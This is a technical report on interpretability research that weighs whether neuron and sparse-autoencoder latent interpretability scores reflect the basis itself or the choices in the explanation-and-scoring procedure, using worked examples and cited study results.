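# Is interpretability a property of the basis or of the explanation procedure?

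## What a basis is and what the dispute is about

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long calculation. A training algorithm sets its constants, called weights, by adjusting them on a large body of examples until the outputs are mostly right. A language model is a neural network that takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Nobody chooses the intermediate steps by hand, so nobody knows in advance what the intermediate numbers stand for.

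Researchers commonly divide the inside of a network into many small units, gather passages of text on which a unit is active, and have a language model write a short description of what the passages have in common. They then score the description by how well it predicts the unit's activity on new text. Some ways of dividing up a network yield better scores than others. But the score depends on many choices, only some of which concern the network, so a better score may not mean that the units are closer to the parts the network really computes with. The dispute is over how much of the difference in scores between two sets of units comes from the units themselves, and how much from the other choices.

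### Directions and a rotation

For each token, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. Real layers produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for the argument, and a list of two numbers can be drawn as a point in the plane.

We usually describe a point in the plane by its two coordinates. If we draw a different pair of perpendicular axes through the origin and measure along those instead, we get two different numbers that describe the same point just as completely. A direction here is an arrow of length one from the origin. The projection of a vector onto a direction (multiply matching coordinates, then add up the products) measures how far the vector extends that way. A basis is a set of directions for describing activation vectors. The textbook definition has exactly as many directions as there are dimensions, but interpretability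 researchers often use many more, and this report loosely calls those sets bases too.

Is any basis special to the network itself? Take a layer whose activation vector goes straight into a weighted sum. Let the vector be $h = (1, 2)$ and the weights $(3, 1)$, so that the output is $3 + 2 = 5$. Now rotate the plane by about 53 degrees, with the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

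The vector becomes $(-1, 2)$. Rotating the weights as well gives $(1, 3)$. The output is still $-1 + 6 = 5$, and it would stay the same for any other vector, because rotating both leaves such sums of products unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the argument more generally: applying any invertible transformation to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow produces an identical model with different coordinates. There is little point in asking what the first coordinate means in such a layer.

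Suppose we add a nonlinearity between the vector and the weighted sum. ReLU, a common one, replaces every negative coordinate with zero and leaves the others alone. It does nothing to $(1, 2)$, so the output is still 5. But it turns the rotated vector $(-1, 2)$ into $(0, 2)$, and the output becomes 6. No choice of later weights can repair this. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$ have no negative coordinates before or after the rotation, so ReLU leaves them alone, and any linear repair must undo the rotation on both. Because they point in different directions, a linear map that undoes the rotation on both undoes it everywhere. But undoing the rotation takes $(0, 2)$ to $(1.6, 1.2)$ instead of $(1, 2)$.

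In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) identify which changes of coordinates before a nonlinearity can be matched by a change of coordinates after it. For a nonlinearity $\sigma$ that acts on each coordinate separately, they look for the invertible matrices $A$ that have a partner $B$ with $\sigma(Ax) = B\sigma(x)$ for every $x$. If $\sigma$ is the identity, every invertible matrix qualifies. If $\sigma$ is ReLU, the only matrices that qualify reorder the coordinates and rescale each by a positive factor. If $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, only reorderings qualify. The matrices allowed by ReLU and sigmoid never mix one coordinate with another, so these nonlinearities fix the axes up to order and scale. Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis.

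Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis "a minimal condition for the question to even make sense", where the question is whether a neuron is interpretable. Having a privileged basis does not guarantee that any neuron will be interpretable.

### Three things that go by the name of "the neuron basis"

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Part of each layer is an MLP, which computes

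$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Here $W_1$ expands the input $x$ into a longer vector, $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, and $W_2$ projects the result back to the original length. The coordinates of $\sigma(W_1x + b_1)$ are the MLP's neurons, and by the argument above they form a privileged basis. Many recent models use a gated variant, in which each neuron multiplies two projections of the input after applying a smooth nonlinearity to one of them. This also works coordinate by coordinate, so the neurons remain privileged. But the product can be negative, which makes it less clear what it means for such a neuron to be "active".

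By contrast, the architecture gives no clear reason to single out the coordinates of the MLP's output or of the residual stream. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum over all the neurons, and no elementwise nonlinearity acts on it before it joins the stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that every operation reads from the stream, or adds to it, through a linear map, so one could transform the whole stream, compensate in all the matrices, and have the same function. (They set aside a small dependence on coordinates in the normalisation step.) In practice the coordinates of trained models are not quite arbitrary, evidently because training can favour axes that the architecture does not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attribute this to Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for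 each coordinate, and a later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reaches the same conclusion.

Researchers have loosely called all three sets of coordinates "neurons". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work tracing which units cause a given behaviour used the MLP's outputs as its neuron baseline. Those "neurons" did badly, but there was little reason to expect these coordinates to do well. From here on, "neuron" means a coordinate of the MLP's hidden layer, after the nonlinearity.

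### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Even in a privileged basis, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active in several unrelated kinds of context, such as legal citations and recipes. This could happen in at least two ways, which call for different remedies.

In the first case, each feature (roughly, each property of the input that the network represents) has its own direction, but these directions do not line up with the neuron axes. For example, if one feature lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and another along $(-0.8, 0.6)$, both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes to match these directions gives each axis exactly one feature.

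The second possibility is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by unit arrows 120 degrees apart. The projection of any one arrow onto another is $-\tfrac12$. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the projections onto the three arrows are $1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12$. ReLU sets the negative values to zero and recovers the feature exactly. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the projections are $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1$, so ReLU recovers the right features at half their strength. Such interference does little harm as long as features seldom occur together, and high-dimensional spaces have room for a great many nearly perpendicular arrows. With three features and only two axes, at least one axis must respond to more than one feature, however the axes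 are rotated.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses, quoting a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that superposition occurs in small networks with synthetic data. For large language models it remains a hypothesis, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). The survey adds that the methods that search for superposed features can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Finding such features therefore does not confirm that the model uses superposition.

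### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The best-known of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives the motive: neurons are often polysemantic, and in the residual stream there is little reason to expect features to follow the coordinates anyway. An SAE therefore learns its own directions, usually several times as many as the layer has dimensions. From an activation vector $h$ it computes

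$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

The entries of $z$ are the latents. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

small on average over a large body of text. The first term is the error in rebuilding $h$. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, and it pushes most of them to zero, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. What researchers really want to keep low is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. But a count stays constant under almost all small changes of the weights, so it gives gradient-based training nothing to follow, and the sum stands in for it. The substitute has a loophole, as Barez and colleagues explain: an SAE could halve every activation, double the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and lower the penalty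 without becoming any sparser. Researchers usually close it by holding those columns at length one. Other versions replace the ReLU, either with a separate learned threshold for each latent or with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token.

A transcoder has the same form and a different job. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, feed it the MLP's input $x$ and train it to predict the MLP's output:

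$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

An SAE reconstructs a vector, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. In both, each latent has two directions. Its row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ helps determine when it is active, and its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the output when it is. A score based only on when a latent is active does not depend on the decoder direction, so two transcoders with the same encoder and quite different decoders would get the same score.

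This looks much like the formula for the MLP itself, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) starts from that resemblance. An MLP's output is already a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each weighted by that neuron's activation, so this decomposition requires no extra training. The neurons are therefore a serious alternative to the learned latents, and it is reasonable to ask what the latents add.

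### What a score depends on

For scoring, a unit is a direction together with an activation rule, which turns a projection into an activation. Its score depends on both, as well as on the network under study and the text run through it. It also depends on which examples the researchers sample, on the explainer (the language model that writes the description) and on the scorer (the language model that predicts activations from that description).

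Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, argue that scores of this kind make it hard to separate the interpretability of the latents from the process of generating and scoring explanations. Each stage involves settings and prompts that are likely to affect the result. They also question the underlying assumption that an interpretable latent must have a meaning that fits into a few words. They consider it enough for a person to grasp the pattern intuitively and so tell active examples from inactive ones.

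The activation rule is the most awkward item on the list, because changing it alone can change how accurate a description is. Suppose the projections onto some direction, over six tokens, are 0.1, 0.2, 3.0, 0.1, 2.8 and 0.3, and the two large values fall on numerals. Under ReLU the unit is active on all six tokens, and the description "numerals" is wrong about four of them. With a threshold of 1 the unit is active only on the two numerals, and the description is right both times. The direction, model, text and description are the same in both cases. SAEs come with a rule that makes most latents inactive on most tokens, but neurons, as the model uses them, often do not. Neurons can be given such a rule by keeping only the $k$ strongest on each token and setting the rest to zero. If that closed a gap in interpretability between neurons and latents, it would be hard to argue that the directions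 had caused the gap.

### The rival views

An early version of the dispute concerned only directions. *Network Dissection* (2017), a study of image classifiers, set out two hypotheses about why single units so often match human concepts. The first is that concepts appear along most directions, so the neurons are not special. The second is that training converges on a special basis that lines up with the concepts. Both hypotheses assume that the measuring procedure is reliable. But in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a fuller account of the same method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) concede that their results depend on the fixed list of labelled visual concepts they match units against. A unit that tracks something intelligible but missing from the list will score badly, so the procedure could also be a source of the gap in scores between single units and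 other directions.

We write $p$ for the whole procedure and $S_p(A)$ for the average score it gives to units of kind $A$. If interpretability is a property of the basis, a score is an imperfect measurement of a fact about the units. A weak explainer may lower all the scores, but it should not change their order, so if $S_p(A) > S_p(B)$ for one reasonable procedure, the same should hold for the others. If interpretability is a property of the procedure, some equally reasonable procedure $q$ will give $S_q(A) \le S_q(B)$. The likely cause would be that $p$ suits units like $A$ for some reason that has little to do with their directions, such as how rarely they are active.

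Without a standard for "reasonable" procedures that is independent of the ranking, a defender of the basis could dismiss every inconvenient procedure as unreasonable, and the view would predict nothing. Paulo and Belrose offer such a standard when they treat human judgement as the gold standard and accept language models as judges only so far as they agree with people.

Even if bases rank in the same order under every explanation procedure, this isn't enough to show that interpretability is a property of the basis. If every procedure gives higher scores to units that are active on few tokens, such units will score well under all of them, whatever their directions. A null model can test for this. It keeps the sparsity and the procedure the same but takes its directions at random or from an untrained network. If the null model scores just as well, the order was stable because of the sparsity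 and the procedures' shared bias, not the directions.

An intermediate view is that interpretability belongs to a unit and its interpreter together. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), a function is interpretable to a user to the extent that the user's own reasoning about the inputs agrees with what the function does. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) divides the complexity of an explanation into two parts. The first comes from describing the model's components and their wiring, and depends on the model alone. The second comes from connecting those components to the interpreter's own concepts, and grows with the distance between the components and the concepts. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a transcoder latent whose strongest tokens include "kowski", "zyk" and "chenko". Someone who recognizes these as parts of Eastern European surnames can describe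 the latent in two or three words, but to anyone else they are a list of odd syllables.

A relative property need not be arbitrary. Solubility, for example, is a relation between a substance and a solvent, and chemists can measure it once they have named both. On the intermediate view, a ranking of bases would hold for a class of interpreters, perhaps a wide one, and might change between interpreters who know very different things. It should not change with details that belong to neither the unit nor the interpreter, such as how many passages the explainer sees or how strongly the unit is active in them. If such details can reverse a ranking, the procedure view is right about that comparison, unless we treat interpretability as a relation among a unit, an interpreter and a sampling scheme.

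## How an explanation is written and scored

The procedure $p$ usually has four steps: recording every unit's activations on a large body of text, choosing passages that activate each unit, having the explainer describe those passages, and having the scorer test the description on new passages. At each step, some settings help one kind of unit more than another.

### Simulation scoring

The procedure goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. According to Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), for each neuron GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts from the text on which the neuron was most active, with each token's activation shown beside it as a whole number from 0 to 10. To get these numbers, Bills and colleagues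 set negative activations to zero, scaled the rest so that the neuron's maximum became 10, and rounded.

To test the description, they gave GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts, without the activations, and had it predict a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_i$, where $i$ runs over all tokens of all the test excerpts together:

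$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

Bars denote averages. The score is 1 if the predictions match the activations up to a shift and a positive rescaling, and around 0 if the predictions are useless.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain a more demanding test, ablation scoring, in *Automated Interpretability*. It replaces the neuron's activations inside the network with the predicted ones, then compares the resulting change in the network's output with the change from replacing them with the neuron's average. Bills and colleagues found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for this test and mostly used that.

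Which excerpts should the test use? Many neurons are rarely active, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. The usual answer was to mix five of the neuron's top excerpts with five random ones. But then a simulator can do fairly well by telling the two groups apart, without getting any individual token right. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, splits the correlation into two parts:

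$$r = \eta\hat\eta\, r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_w .$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between the excerpts' averages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. $r_b$ is the correlation between the two sets of averages, and $r_w$ is the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's average from its tokens' values. If a simulator predicts a single number for each excerpt, $\hat\eta = 1$, the term with $r_w$ vanishes, and the score can still be as high as $\eta$. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. Chen doesn't regard credit for telling excerpts apart as a defect, since a description that names the subject of the top excerpts deserves some. But the score alone doesn't show how much of it comes from telling excerpts apart.

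Most neurons still had low-scoring descriptions. About a thousand, or 0.33%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI calls most of these neurons "not very interesting" in its announcement of the same title.

In one of the project's experiments, which bears directly on the dispute about bases, the researchers started from random directions in one layer and alternated between describing each direction and adjusting it to raise its correlation with the predicted activations. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons of the same layer. The network, explainer and scorer were the same in both cases, so the choice of direction can make a very large difference to the score. However, the search selected these directions for their scores, so the result gives no reason to think that the network makes special use of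 them.

### Detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a pipeline for SAE latents that needs less compute, and much later work uses it or something like it.

The first step is to record the latents' activations on 10 million tokens of web text. The choice of text determines which latents can be scored. In one SAE with 131,000 latents, about 15% of the latents in a typical layer were never active on this text, and 30% were active at most 200 times. On the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%. An average score therefore covers only the latents that are active often enough to test.

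For each latent, the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model) reads 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent is active. Delimiters mark the active tokens, and their activation strengths are listed after each passage. The instructions call for a concise description and forbid lists of possible interpretations. This is sensible if each latent has one meaning, but it leaves little room to describe a latent with several.

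The test uses 100 active and 100 inactive passages. The active passages come in equal numbers from each tenth of the latent's activation range, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. Paulo and colleagues treat the description as a classifier that should separate active passages from inactive ones. They reason that a latent is zero almost everywhere, so most of its variation lies in whether it is active at all.

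In detection, the scorer reads the description and five passages at a time and decides for each passage whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are between delimiters, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In the correct items these are the active tokens, and in the others they are not. For both tests the score is the balanced accuracy,

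$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12\,(\text{share of active items accepted} + \text{share of inactive items rejected}),$$

which is 0.5 for guessing.

Surprisal scoring relies on a language model's probabilities. For a passage $x$ and a description $z$, one computes $\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$, where $\tilde z$ is the stock description "Various unrelated sentences". A good description should make active passages more probable and do less for inactive ones. Embedding scoring uses a small model that turns texts into vectors, and measures how similar the vector of the description is to that of each passage. In both cases the score is the probability that a random active passage gets a higher value than a random inactive one. (A fifth new method, intervention scoring, concerns a latent's effect on the model's output.)

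Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings and estimated what they would cost, using Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer where the method calls for a large model and 100 passages per latent:

| Score | What the description is used to predict | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | strength on every token | 0.60 | $3,600 or $18,700 |
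| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens are the active ones | 0.69 | $676 |
| Detection | whether the passage is active | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | whether the passage is active | 0.34 | not given |
| Embedding | whether the passage is active | 0.32 | about $50 |

Simulation has two prices because the cheaper version needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens of the prompt, which providers of the leading closed models do not offer. Without these probabilities, the scorer has to write out its predictions token by token.

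Paulo and Belrose wanted to trust language models as judges only as far as they agree with people, and fuzzing scores agree with people best. Their own alternative, intruder detection, needs no descriptions. But the human ratings have limits. People judged 81 descriptions against 700 passages, on a four-step scale from a description unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of its tokens. The scale seems designed for active passages, and if so, the ratings are little evidence of whether a description would also fit passages where the latent is inactive. All the units were SAE latents, so a score could rank latents much as people do and still be unfair to neurons.

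The scores often disagree. Across 800 descriptions, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing, 0.44 with detection and 0.15 with surprisal. One latent, described as "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scores 0.97 in fuzzing, where the scorer only has to distinguish marked links from other marked text. It scores 0.19 in simulation, where the scorer has to identify which parts of a link are active. Another latent, described roughly as "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scores 0.90 in fuzzing because the marked verbs fit the description, but 0.43 in detection because almost any passage contains such a verb. The first description doesn't specify where in a link the latent is active, the second doesn't specify the context in which the verbs activate it, and each scoring method detects only some of these faults.

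### Top passages or the whole range

Bills and colleagues showed the explainer only the passages that activated the neuron most. Paulo and colleagues compared this with drawing passages at random from all active ones, and with drawing equally from every level of activation. Descriptions written from top passages were more specific, which made inactive passages easier to rule out, but they did not cover many of the weaker activations. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 for descriptions from top passages and 0.77 for descriptions from all levels, and the detection scores were 0.72 and 0.74, respectively.

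For one latent in the language model Gemma 2 9B, for example, the explainer saw the passages that activated it most strongly and concluded that it responds to the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Passages from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the heroine of a television series, and the description written from them covers both groups. This broader description scored 0.95 in fuzzing and 0.93 in detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one.

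The wider sample can also produce a worse description. For another latent, the top passages were plainly about food, often leftovers, and the description written from them scored 0.89 on both tests. When the explainer was given passages from the whole range, it wrote a vague description of tokens near prepositions and articles, which scored little better than chance.

Sample size seems to matter less. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with 10 passages, 0.76 with 40, and 0.75 with 60.

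In a July 2024 blog post about an earlier version of the pipeline, the research group EleutherAI says wider samples tend to do better because scores should rise when the explainer's passages resemble the test passages. The choice of test passages therefore matters a great deal. If the test also used only top passages, it would not reveal the weakness of the narrow descriptions.

### A neuron with two meanings

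Here is an invented example. A neuron is active in legal citations and in recipes, and its description is "legal citations". If we draw active test passages from all levels of activation, 60% of them are legal citations. The scorer accepts exactly those and correctly rejects 95% of the inactive passages. The balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac12(0.60 + 0.95) = 0.775 .$$

Suppose the neuron responds more strongly to legal citations than to recipes, so that 95% of its top passages are legal citations. If we test only on top passages, the accuracy becomes

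$$\tfrac12(0.95 + 0.95) = 0.95 .$$

The neuron has not changed, nor have its description or the scorer.

A hypothetical SAE latent has a single meaning and a slightly imperfect description, which covers 90% of the active passages at every level and rejects 95% of the inactive ones. It scores 0.925 on either test. This is 15 points higher than the neuron when passages come from all levels, but 2.5 points lower when only top passages are used. So $S_p(A) > S_p(B)$ but $S_q(A) < S_q(B)$, as the procedure view predicts, provided that both procedures are reasonable.

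*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) objects to the top-only test because it ignores weaker activations and doesn't check whether passages that fit the description actually activate the unit. One defence of the test is that weak activations may be mere interference between overlapping directions, as with the three arrows in the plane. EleutherAI did find that weak activations tend to be less related to the feature the latent otherwise seems to represent.

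The definition of a unit includes its activation rule, and this definition settles most of the question. If weak activations shouldn't count, the rule should exclude them with a higher threshold, and the same policy can then apply to both neurons and latents. Testing only on top passages without changing the rule scores a different unit from the one being described. In the example, a higher threshold would make the neuron a unit that is active almost only on legal citations, and a score of 0.95 would then be fair.

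### Drawing the inactive passages

A description can be too narrow or too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop after don't" is too narrow and has low recall, meaning that it covers too few of the active cases. The description "the word stop" has low precision because it is so broad that too many of the cases it covers are inactive.

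Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use a small example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* to show why a score must account for both precision and recall. A neuron in an image model is active on pets, and the test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, but only "pet" has both. They then tested 18 ways of scoring on many units, removing or adding labels at random to see whether the score would fall as the description became too narrow or too broad. Only five passed. Correlation passed when computed over an ordinary sample but failed over a mixture of top and random inputs. A test on highly active inputs alone, which measures only recall, also failed.

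Random inactive passages are a weak test of precision when a unit is rarely active. Paulo and colleagues point out that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of their data. A hundred random passages will probably contain no "stop", so the test would miss the false positives that the broad description could cause.

We can work out how this affects a comparison of bases. Let a unit be active in a fraction $f$ of all passages, and let its description have recall $R$ and precision $P$. The description fits $fR/P$ of all passages, and a share $1-P$ of these are inactive. Assuming the scorer applies the description without error, the share of inactive passages that it wrongly accepts is

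$$q = \frac{fR(1-P)}{P(1-f)}, \qquad \mathrm{BA} = \tfrac12(R + 1 - q) .$$

A description that covers every active passage and an equal number of inactive ones has $R = 1$ and $P = 0.5$. Its balanced accuracy is 99.95% for a latent active in 0.1% of passages, but 83.3% for a neuron active in 25% of passages. Since $R$ and $P$ are the same in both cases, the gap of over 16 points comes entirely from how often the units are active. SAE training makes latents activate rarely, so this effect favours them over ordinary neurons.

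Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-scoring descriptions are extremely vague. EleutherAI had a language model write ten passages to fit each description, and for a significant share of descriptions, the passages did not activate the latent it described. Some of those descriptions may have left out necessary context, but the model may also have been bad at writing the passages.

Units that are active very often cause the opposite problem, because there may be hardly any inactive passages to draw. If a neuron had a 10% chance of being active on each token, independently of the others, only about 3% of 32-token passages would contain no activity ($0.9^{32} \approx 0.034$). Zhang and Wang describe both extremes. When passages are drawn purely at random, the test for a rarely active unit may contain no active cases, and any description then passes if the scorer always predicts inactivity.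 If a unit is almost always active, its test may contain no inactive cases that could expose a false alarm. Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages solves the first problem, but not always the second. Paulo and colleagues made their neurons sparse before scoring them.

One remedy is to choose harder inactive passages. Paulo and colleagues suggest passages that activate latents with nearly the same decoder direction. This would expose the description "the word stop" as too broad if one of those latents were active on "stop" in other contexts. But latents in a wider SAE often have closer neighbours, so they would face a harder test than latents in a narrower one. For comparing bases, it would be better to choose hard passages by a method that doesn't depend on the basis, such as looking for the same token in other contexts.

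Another difficulty with fuzzing is deciding which tokens to mark in the incorrect items. The software on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions and scores of latents, marks more tokens in these items than in the correct ones. For GPT-2 latents, it marks an average of 3.6 tokens in incorrect items and 1.9 in correct ones. Chen found that a rule that only counts the marks, and is told how many the incorrect items have, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the descriptions. However, the scorers do not seem to use this shortcut. When Chen gave both kinds of items matching marks, the counting rule fell to chance, while a Llama scorer's accuracy changed by only 0.001. Paulo and colleagues also got a median of 0.51 when they gave the scorer descriptions belonging to other latents. A scorer that could succeed by counting would probably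 have done better.

### Strength or mere activity

Simulation tests how well an explanation predicts the strength of a unit's activation, while detection and fuzzing test how well it predicts whether the unit activates at all. The difference is small for a unit that is either strongly active or at zero, but it can be large for a neuron with many weak activations.

In the earlier example, the six projections were 0.1, 0.2, 3.0, 0.1, 2.8 and 0.3, and the description "numerals" was wrong about four tokens under ReLU. If a simulator predicts 10 for the two numerals and 0 for the rest, the correlation with the true activations is 0.998, because the weak activations are so small compared with the strong ones that they hardly affect it. Tests that only check whether a unit is active therefore penalize units with a long tail of weak activations more than simulation does. A comparison between neurons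 and latents may give quite different results depending on which scoring method it uses, even if the explainer and passages are the same for both.

A yes-or-no test is lenient, but it cannot detect when a description gets the strengths of a feature's activations wrong. Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features and gave each a correct description and a false one that swapped its strong and medium activations. Both descriptions had the feature active in the same places. Tests that checked only whether a feature was active scored the correct description higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. Predicting strength in fixed steps did so for 67, and their own method, in which the scorer ranks a weak, a medium and a strong example, did so for all 80.

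The fixed steps did worse partly because a single outlier can erase most of what the simulator was supposed to predict, a problem that could affect some bases more than others. If a unit's usual activations are 2 and 4 but it once reached 100, scaling the maximum to 10 and rounding turns both usual values into 0. Ranking avoids this because it depends only on the order of the activations.

### How much depends on the draw

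Even with all the settings fixed, a latent's score can depend on which passages are drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored SAE latents in two language models, using a different random draw of active passages each time. They estimated what share of the variance in scores came from lasting differences between latents. A share of 1 would mean that every draw gave each latent the same score. For the smaller model, the estimates were about 0.35 for fuzzing, 0.18 for detection and slightly below zero for simulation. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another only slightly more than expected by chance.

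This makes it hard to pick out the most interpretable latents. It matters less for $S_p(A)$, which is an average over many units, so much of the random variation cancels out. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of the choice of text, which can shift all the scores together. Across four collections of text, the smaller model's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but its average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. Van der Ben and colleagues found only small differences between kinds of SAE, and the gap between neurons and latents may well be larger. Still, if one study scores neurons on one collection of text and another scores latents on a different one, their simulation scores could differ by 0.14 even if the units are equally interpretable.

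## Changing the explainer or doing without explanations

If a better explainer raised every unit's score by five points, the gap between neurons and latents would stay the same. The explainer can cause the gap only if it works better on one kind of unit than the other. For example, a weak explainer might do well on a latent with one meaning but miss two of a neuron's three meanings. Researchers can test for this by keeping the units fixed and changing the explainer, or by scoring the units without any descriptions.

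### Stronger explainers

In 2023, OpenAI reported that average scores rose with the capability of the explainer, and that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people. Paulo and colleagues later found that the gains level off. For SAE latents, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 with descriptions by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, 0.76 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.75 with the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Descriptions by people, who covered only 100 latents, also scored 0.75. In simulation, people's descriptions scored higher than those of the two larger models, at 0.36 compared with about 0.30. Changing the scorer had a similar effect. On the same descriptions, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 with the small model as scorer and 0.76 with either of the larger ones.

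In the same experiments, latents of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, and sparsified neurons had at most 0.62. This gap of 0.14 is more than twice the difference between the best and the worst explainer. But the explainers were compared only on latents, so a better explainer might help neurons more than it helps latents.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had a language model write many descriptions of each neuron in a sample, kept the one with the best simulation score for each neuron, and fine-tuned the explainer on the selected descriptions. The fine-tuned explainer then wrote 25 descriptions of every neuron, and they again kept the best one.

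Selecting the best of several descriptions can greatly raise a single neuron's score. Five descriptions of one neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best one identified word fragments containing "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB". Anyone who had seen only one of the other four would probably have called the neuron uninterpretable. For 100 random neurons, scores on new passages differed from the original ones by only 0.04 on average, which suggests that picking the best of 25 descriptions did not just reward luck.

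On those new passages, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron and could see the scores while revising. Because the simulator was trained on descriptions much like the automated ones, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama model as the simulator. The automated descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.34, but changing the simulator moved both averages by more than 0.2, several times the gap between the automated and expert descriptions. We can therefore learn very little about the two bases by comparing a neuron score from one simulator with a latent score from another. Both sets of scores also come mostly from the passages that activated each neuron most, so we can't tell from them whether the descriptions cover weaker activations.

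Fine-tuning works for latents too. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) insert a latent's decoder direction into a language model's residual stream and train the model to describe it. They reward each description according to the latent's highest activation on texts that another model writes to fit it. They compared the fine-tuned model's descriptions with ones from Neuronpedia by generative accuracy, which measures how reliably texts written from a description activate the latent. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, this was 21% for descriptions by GPT-4o mini, 39% for GPT-5, 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% for the fine-tuned explainer. The scores were closer on a measure of how well the descriptions capture activating inputs, at 63%, 77%, 71% and 77%, respectively.

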